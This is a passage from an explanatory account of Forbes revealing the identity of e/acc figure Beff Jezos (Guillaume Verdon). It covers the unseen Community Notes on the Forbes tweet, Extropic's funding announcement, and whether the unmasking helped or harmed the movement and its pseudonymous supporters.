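A rival note agreed that *Forbes* had clearly doxed someone, but argued that "nothing in their tweet is misleading" and that the complaint should have been a reply instead of a note, according to Birdwatch Archive. This was a good objection, because a tweet can be accurate even if publishing it was wrong.

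Another note with the same wording as the first followed just after midnight UTC on 3 December. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023) lists its only recorded status as "needs more ratings". Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* explains that notes with that status are not displayed, so the public apparently never saw this one. It was also attached to a different tweet, whose ID encodes a time of 20:45 UTC on 2 December, hours after users had rated the first note. The Birdwatch Archive page doesn't identify who posted the tweet.

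The first note's final status is unknown. It was probably never shown to the public, since a study of 1.76 million notes, reported by Fortune, found that more than 90 per cent never were. There is no evidence that Twitter displayed any of the notes about the unmasking.

### Verdon in public

Verdon posted a photograph of himself under his real name the day after *Forbes* revealed it, according to a caption in The New Atlantis. On 4 December Extropic announced that it had raised $14.1 million in a first funding round led by the investment firm Kindred Ventures. The announcement began with an "incoming transmission from the future" and mentioned "the techno-capital machine", but it didn't mention e/acc or Beff Jezos. A line under BetaKit's headline described the company as "run by @BasedBeffJezos".

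Verdon said he had wanted to "get in front of" the story for the sake of his company, so the article probably determined when he announced the funding. The article is unlikely to have attracted the money, because investors don't normally agree to a round that size in three days and his backers were the people who had warned him.

A week after the article, Jezos discussed it in Upstream's *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023), with bayeslord among the other guests. The episode's description reported his loss of anonymity but still called him "the anonymous co-founder" of e/acc. By the end of the month, Mollman wrote that Jezos had been speaking openly as himself on podcasts and elsewhere.

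He also kept using the persona, which no longer hid his identity but still separated two ways of talking. *Fortune* still called him "Beff Jezos" in a headline on 30 December, and he later debated the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy under that name. *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, a LessWrong essay, treated him in the debate as almost a new character, "the Good Jezos".

### Whether it helped the movement

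The unmasking brought e/acc publicity and some unexpected sympathy. Fridman opened his interview with the *Forbes* article and the two identities it had linked, so the interview might not have happened without the article, or at least not that month. Mowshowitz observed that Jezos had responded by admitting his identity, "declaring victory" and promoting his start-up, and called this "totally the right strategic play".

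Those benefits went more to Verdon than to e/acc, and the exposure may have done harm even though he responded to it successfully. Pseudonymous supporters with ordinary jobs saw that a reporter could identify them from their voices, and some may have stopped speaking in Spaces. Their withdrawal would have been harder to notice than a founder's podcast appearances. The article also tied a movement that called itself leaderless to one man, which made it easier for opponents to judge e/acc by his opinions or his business.

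The Jezos account probably gained followers that week, but other events make any wider effect of the unmasking hard to measure. Sam Altman had returned to OpenAI ten days before the article appeared, and Gina Raimondo criticised "effective acceleration" the day after. Kevin Roose's *New York Times* column of 10 December might have been published anyway, since he had attended the November party.

Comparing follower counts across accounts could separate some of these causes. A sudden rise for Jezos alone after 1 December would suggest that the unmasking was responsible, while a similar rise for bayeslord and several smaller e/acc accounts would suggest general interest in AI. A researcher could look for harm by checking whether more pseudonymous supporters deleted their accounts or stopped hosting Spaces in December than in November. Nobody seems to have published any of these figures. For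 now, it seems most likely that the unmasking helped e/acc's publicity in the short run but harmed Verdon's privacy. The extent of the harm to supporters who still wanted to stay anonymous is unknown.
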